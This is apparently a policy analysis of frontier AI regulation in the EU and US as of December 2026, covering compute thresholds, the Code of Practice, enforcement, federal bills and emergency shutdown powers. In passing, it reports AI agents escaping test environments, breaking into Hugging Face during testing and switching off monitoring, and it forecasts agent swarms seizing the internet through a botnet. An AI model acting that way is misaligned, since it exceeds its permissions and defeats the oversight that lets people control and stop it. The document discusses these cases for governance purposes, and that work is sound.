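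Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. This matters for AI agents because the Act has no separate category for them.

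For a typical language model, training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

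A developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue under Article 52 that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no such risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the stricter duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

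### From training to market

A developer that plans to train the larger model in the example above must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that notice can be due this early because training a large model takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power beforehand. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

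Article 53 sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence, with its weights, are exempt from the duties to document the model and explain it to other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

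Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

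The developer never has to wait for approval. It notifies the Commission, does the required work and releases the model when it believes it has complied, so the Commission would normally act against a dangerous model only after its release.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires mitigation but does not specify how much is enough. To fill the gap, the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The independent experts who drafted it included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

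The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs must first write a safety framework that defines risk tiers, explains which are acceptable and describes the protections needed at each. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, a forecast that few developers have had to give a regulator in writing.

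The company then takes each model through four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
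2. **Analyse them.** The company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It keeps monitoring after release.
3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable**, by comparing the results with the tiers it set beforehand.
4. **Add protections if it is not**, and start again from the first step.

An invented example has three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest tier, a model cannot get out of a well-built test environment. In the next, it sometimes can, but monitoring reliably catches it. In the third, it can get out and hide what it is doing. A company might accept the second tier with round-the-clock monitoring and reject the third. If tests then put a new model in the third tier, the company would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. Under the commitment, as quoted by the Future of Life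 Institute, signatories decide whether to proceed with developing or using the model, as well as whether to sell it.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies or they cannot find anyone qualified. The first exception mostly helps a company that is updating its own model, because competitors rarely disclose enough to allow a comparison.

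The results go into a model report, in which the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office also sees the framework unredacted, so it starts with more information than METR could publish about Anthropic. Signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53, by contrast, relies mainly on publication.

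The table gives the timetable for a company that has signed the Code.

| Stage | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or training | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations |
| Before release | Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| After confirming the framework | Send it to the AI Office | Five business days |
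| Before release | Complete all four steps of the risk process | Before the model goes on the market |
| After release | Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate |
| After a serious incident | Send a first report to the AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The last row differs usefully from the American laws because the Code requires a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to be reported within five days, even if nobody dies. In California, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

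### Who signed

The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon, IBM and Germany's Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. As of January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

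A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, and it may face closer scrutiny. But it has more room to dispute what the Act requires. For example, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. A company such as Meta could claim that thorough internal tests are enough, and the courts have not settled the point.

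### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission now has several powers, which it would normally use in order of severity.

Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the case, which is often quicker than disputing a fine.

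A developer that ignores a request from the Commission can be fined under Article 101. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can impose. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

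A recall works best on a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. If the model's weights have been published, a recall could not remove the copies that others already have.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests. One set concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

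The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

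The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had questioned, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also reports Virkkunen's view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that such warnings might be partly marketing.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies a second round of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents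 were doing. The Commission was still analysing the replies to the first round, and she said formal investigations were possible.

The Commission has used its mildest power against these companies twice, and had announced no fine or recall under these rules by early December. Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, and the Commission is asking the right questions about incidents. But a reporting duty has partly failed if the regulator has to learn about incidents from a newspaper. A developer also cannot report an escape it has not noticed, whatever the deadline. The Commission would need to check developers' monitoring, which is the purpose of its power to evaluate models.

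It may not have enough people to do so. When they finished the Code, the chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole Act. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said that the office's technical staff were excellent but few, and that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. The AI Office has since set up a reporting tool for whistleblowers, another of their recommendations. According to Mätzler, it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

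### Objections to the rules

The most technical objection is that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. The chairs of the safety chapter, who share part of this concern, wrote the Code on the assumption that it would apply to five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could cross 10^25 operations within a few years. Rules written for the world's most advanced models would then apply to many ordinary ones. A developer with better methods could also build a dangerous model with less compute.

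The Act handles this problem better than the American state laws do, at least on paper. Providers can challenge the presumption, the Commission can designate smaller models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission says the threshold is under review. But these remedies depend on officials noticing problems and acting on them. Designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so it would probably miss the specialised biological model that Newsom's veto message brings to mind. The chairs suggested either raising the threshold, which would reduce the burden on ordinary models, or adding tests of capability. Only the tests would help to find small dangerous models.

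Critics also object that the Code lets each company set its own risk tiers, so a company could choose lax ones, meet them and release its model. SB 53 has a similar weakness, but the EU's safeguards are stronger. Signatories must justify their tiers to the AI Office before release, and a company that follows a lax framework can still breach Article 55, because the Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If a signatory weakens its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it must record what changed and why and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, but the Code does not automatically block the change. How much the tiers constrain companies will depend on whether the AI Office ever tells a company that its tiers are too lax.

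A more serious gap concerns models that never leave the company. The Act's definition excludes models in research and development before release, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the law as covering only models placed on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a broader view, counting internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also discusses a recital that exempts some purely internal uses of models, but not of systemic-risk models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

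The attack on Hugging Face shows why the gap matters, because OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was testing them. If a model involved had not yet reached the EU market, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and that OpenAI signed a Code that covers a model's whole life. That reply is reasonable for a model the company plans to release. It is much weaker for a model that a company in California uses only internally to speed up its own research, which is the case that most worries people concerned about recursive self-improvement. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess risks from internal use.

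The last common objection is cost. Evaluations, outside testers and reports cost roughly the same whether a model has a million customers or a thousand, so they burden small developers most. The rules might also lead a company to delay or skip a European release. Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, although that dispute was mostly about data protection. The Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and for the largest ones testing costs little compared with training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code, which suggests they found its terms tolerable. I expect the cost argument to become stronger if the threshold stays at 10^25 and hundreds of models cross it.

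### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Complaints about cost and complexity led the EU to amend the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. The rules for sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The Omnibus also extended some simplified procedures from small companies to somewhat larger ones.

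It tightened the law in other places. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office now also oversees AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, so one regulator can oversee both a company's model and its products.

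The Omnibus did not change the core rules for general-purpose models. The threshold is still 10^25 operations, the duties in Article 53 are the same, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring software while enforcing those for frontier models. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

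## The White House accord and the federal bills in the US Congress

In December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models. It had a short voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies, and a growing number of competing bills. Most of the bills borrow requirements from the state laws, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. They differ most over who could stop a dangerous model and how much they would have to prove first.

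### The accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead of Brockman.

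"Super intelligence" here is just Trump's new name for AI. In an executive order signed the same day, he told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The order also gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

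Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. A separate internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess it too. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, reports that the companies also promised their models would "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

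As a governance framework, the accord sets duties and provides for an auditor to check them, but it gives no one the power to enforce them and sets no penalty for breaking them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. None of the four layers requires a company to show the results to the public or to an official. If an auditor concluded that a model was unsafe, only the company could stop the model.

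Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the text he signed leaves open the possibility of binding rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

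The promises could still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter think such voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If someone sued a developer over an injury, a judge might ask why the developer had no outside auditor when six of the largest companies had agreed to use one. A signatory that publicised its commitment and then ignored it might face a claim that it misled the public, like California's claim against OpenAI.

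Little happened under the accord for two months. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the force must deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

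These dates make the accord easier to judge, because by February anyone can ask whether all six companies have an auditor. Their order is also odd, since an auditor hired in December could spend a month assessing controls before the company has settled the minimum standard they should meet.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its leading Democratic backer is Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the bill was developed as part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June. Because it is a separate bill, Congress can vote on frontier models without settling the rest of AI policy.

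Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science the same day. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill was introduced in June, perhaps because of the earlier draft.

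The bill sorts developers into three tiers by size, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
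| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, says it covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's revenue threshold for large developers is far below California's $500 million a year, so fewer rich start-ups would fall below it. But a company that spent $5 billion on training and sold only $20 million worth of products in three years would still not count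 as large.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold.

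### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as under California's SB 53. But the under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so developers could not make them as weak or vague as they liked.

The bill also separates two jobs that people often call auditing. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

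"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and has a one in ten chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes, although few people outside the company would accept those odds. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but it has trial data, and the patients who run the risk are mostly the ones who benefit. A verifier would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply that kind of estimate.

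Failing the assessment would not automatically block a release. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about them. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. Under the bill, the under secretary would specify by regulation when corrections become compulsory.

Verifiers would have much better access than METR had at Anthropic. They could see unredacted records and talk to staff. They would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could redact the public version, but the under secretary could rule that it had redacted too much.

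Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, the arrangement that corrupted credit ratings before 2008. To reduce the risk of corruption, Obernolte and Trahan would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. However, verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits, because an injured person could win only by proving wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Some immunity is probably necessary, since few firms would enter a business in which one error could bring claims worth billions. But this immunity would leave the loss of a licence as the main deterrent to careless work, and an official who has licensed only two or three verifiers will be reluctant to remove one.

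The rules on incidents are stricter than California's. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so an attack like July's would probably have to be reported. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough information to reasonably believe it has occurred. In New York, the 72 hours start later, when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. If people were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation, so a report that arrives a month late could lead to fines of about $30 million.

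Unlike SB 53, the bill does not protect whistleblowers, although employees are often the only people who could tell the government that a company had left something out of its reports.

### The emergency order

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the House text, this power covers a model's development and its use inside the company, as well as its release. California's and New York's frontier laws give no official such a power, and it is uncertain whether the EU's equivalent covers models that are never released outside the company.

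An invented case shows how quickly the secretary could act:

1. **1 March.** A verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to tell the secretary.
2. **4 March.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
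3. **14 March.** This is the developer's last day to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. **13 April.** The secretary must have held the hearing and decided.
5. **18 April.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

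The secretary could therefore stop a model within hours on a preliminary judgment, but would need a documented case to keep it stopped for more than six weeks. This is sensible when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests on biological weapons were, because the government can act before the evidence is complete but has a deadline for completing it.

The bill is less clear about how much the secretary would have to prove. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is almost the same definition as in SB 53. "Imminent" means that this risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away, and the bill sets no minimum probability. A developer's lawyers would argue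 that Congress must have meant something stricter.

Before a final order existed, the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary halted a model by mistake and let the order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary review. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that usually favours the government. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

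The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised bans, but if the secretary refused to act, no other agency could. The secretary works for the president, so the power might go unused even in an emergency if the president didn't want to slow AI down.

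### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The word "new" may lead to a lawsuit, since California could argue that obligations already in force are not new.

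States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, as well as rules on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53's whistleblower protection might also survive, since it falls outside the three areas.

The timing is a bigger problem. The pre-emption clause has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits. Verification would start later still, a year after the under secretary had licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. As drafted, the bill would suspend California's rule on frameworks for about a year before the federal one replaced it. A sentence delaying pre-emption until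 the federal duties apply would fix this.

On most points the federal bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace, so someone who wants strict rules could reasonably accept it. But if the federal rules became outdated, states could not fill the gap, and Congress would have to act again. Trahan seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

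### Anthropic's draft and the companies' interests

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it follows a framework that the company published in June. Under that framework, a developer of very large models would be covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A start-up with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough on AI research, which is an improvement on both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

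Under the bill, covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

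The biggest difference from the FRONTIER Act is in how the government could stop a model. The Department of Commerce would be the only agency that could suspend one, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk, in the near term, of a disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

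Judges sometimes grant emergency orders within hours, and a president would find it harder to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary. But the government would need its evidence ready before the model was shut down, and the developer would hold much of that evidence. If tests were inconclusive, the model would probably keep running, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could be shut down while the two sides argued.

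Anthropic would have to obey this law, which makes the draft more credible than a campaign against regulation. But the company would also benefit. It already publishes safety plans and has given METR access, so the new duties would burden it less than a rival that does neither. A single national law would spare it from dealing with several states, and the requirement to go to court protects every large developer, including Anthropic, from a sudden halt. That requirement may still be justified, but members of Congress should want to hear the justification from someone who doesn't sell AI models.

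Companies appear to have softened federal policy once already in 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system that gives the government 30 days to examine frontier models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to the consultant Craig McDonogh, cited in PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing the stricter version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the final order (Fortune, 2026).

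OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules. In the company's response to the June order, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with advice from technical experts. Hardly anyone in Congress would disagree, but the statement does not specify which official could stop a model or what that official would have to prove. A company's interests and the public's are most likely to diverge on those points.

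### Kill switches, testing and licences

Other proposals differ in who would hold the power and when they could use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to push, would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their systems. Crowell & Moring explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

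That power would apply only after harm has occurred. The duty to build the switch may be the more useful half of the bill, because an emergency order would do little if the developer could not carry it out. California dropped a similar duty when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. Since then, OpenAI has disclosed that agents inside the company were able to switch off monitoring, so a regulator would want to test that the switch works while an agent is trying to disable it.

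Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, part of a broad framework he released in July, focuses on testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that mostly writes technical standards, would lead a process to test and verify models. The bill would also ban software designed to get around AI safety controls. Crowell & Moring describe no power to halt a model that does badly in testing. Test results could still matter a great deal if another law, such as the FRONTIER Act, let an official act on them.

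| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what proof | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company alone | Whatever the company decides | Whenever it chooses |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then written findings | At once, for up to 45 days before a final order is needed |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Once the judge agrees |
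| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by an AI system | After the incident |

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed a charter framework that would license the companies themselves. Licensing generally reverses the burden of proof. Under the bills in the table, a model runs until an official has grounds to stop it, whereas a company that needs a licence must satisfy a regulator before it starts. The regulator can stop the company by refusing or withdrawing the licence, without showing that a disaster is close. How quickly it can do so depends on whether it can suspend a licence immediately or must hold a hearing first. People disagree about licences more than about any other part of the timing dispute, and nothing in the surveys suggests that most AI researchers want them.

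Some members of Congress would leave more to the courts. Bills from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and separately from Trahan, would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents over hacking. Lawsuits don't require a new agency or a forecast of catastrophe, but they come after the damage, and a disaster that killed thousands of people could bankrupt the developer before most victims received anything. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants to ban superintelligence.

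### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

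The Democratic majorities are large, but not large enough for the party to ignore the president. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. In the legislative framework it published in March, the White House asked Congress to deal with matters such as child safety, electricity prices and copyright. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for ways to align their bills with that framework, though he thinks this will be difficult.

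The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters must reintroduce it. They will have some new allies. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. But Democrats haven't decided whether to set up a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one in the House because they would lose part of their jurisdiction.

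AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could end up in a final law. The leading candidates are federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and some members also want a kill switch. I think incident reporting is the most likely to pass, because it appears in the FRONTIER Act, in Anthropic's draft and in a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and it doesn't restrict research. A power to stop models will be harder to pass, since each proposal gives it to someone different.

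Lawmakers have not agreed on pre-emption either. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 did not settle what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state laws. The election has made pre-emption more urgent for the companies, because Democrats also gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, and many of the winners promised new rules on technology. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. In the obvious deal, companies would get one national standard and accept binding duties, overseen by a body with the power to enforce them. If Trahan's rewritten bill overrides only the weaker state laws, it will protect the stricter ones but give companies and Republicans much less reason to support it.

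## AI companies' proposals to pace development with shared limits

While Congress argues over who could stop a dangerous model, people inside the AI companies have proposed limits of their own. In July 2026, AI company staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November, OpenAI proposed two kinds of shared limit, one based on how well a model predicts text and the other on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It has not proposed a figure for either. So far, each company has slowed down only when, and for as long as, it chose.

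### Amodei's three steps

As a chief executive, Amodei can set his company's training schedule, which employees cannot do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he linked to the staff letter and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. By pacing, he means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask companies to stop training.

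Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

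Amodei changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on it, but his argument for studying today's models more closely does not depend on that timeline.

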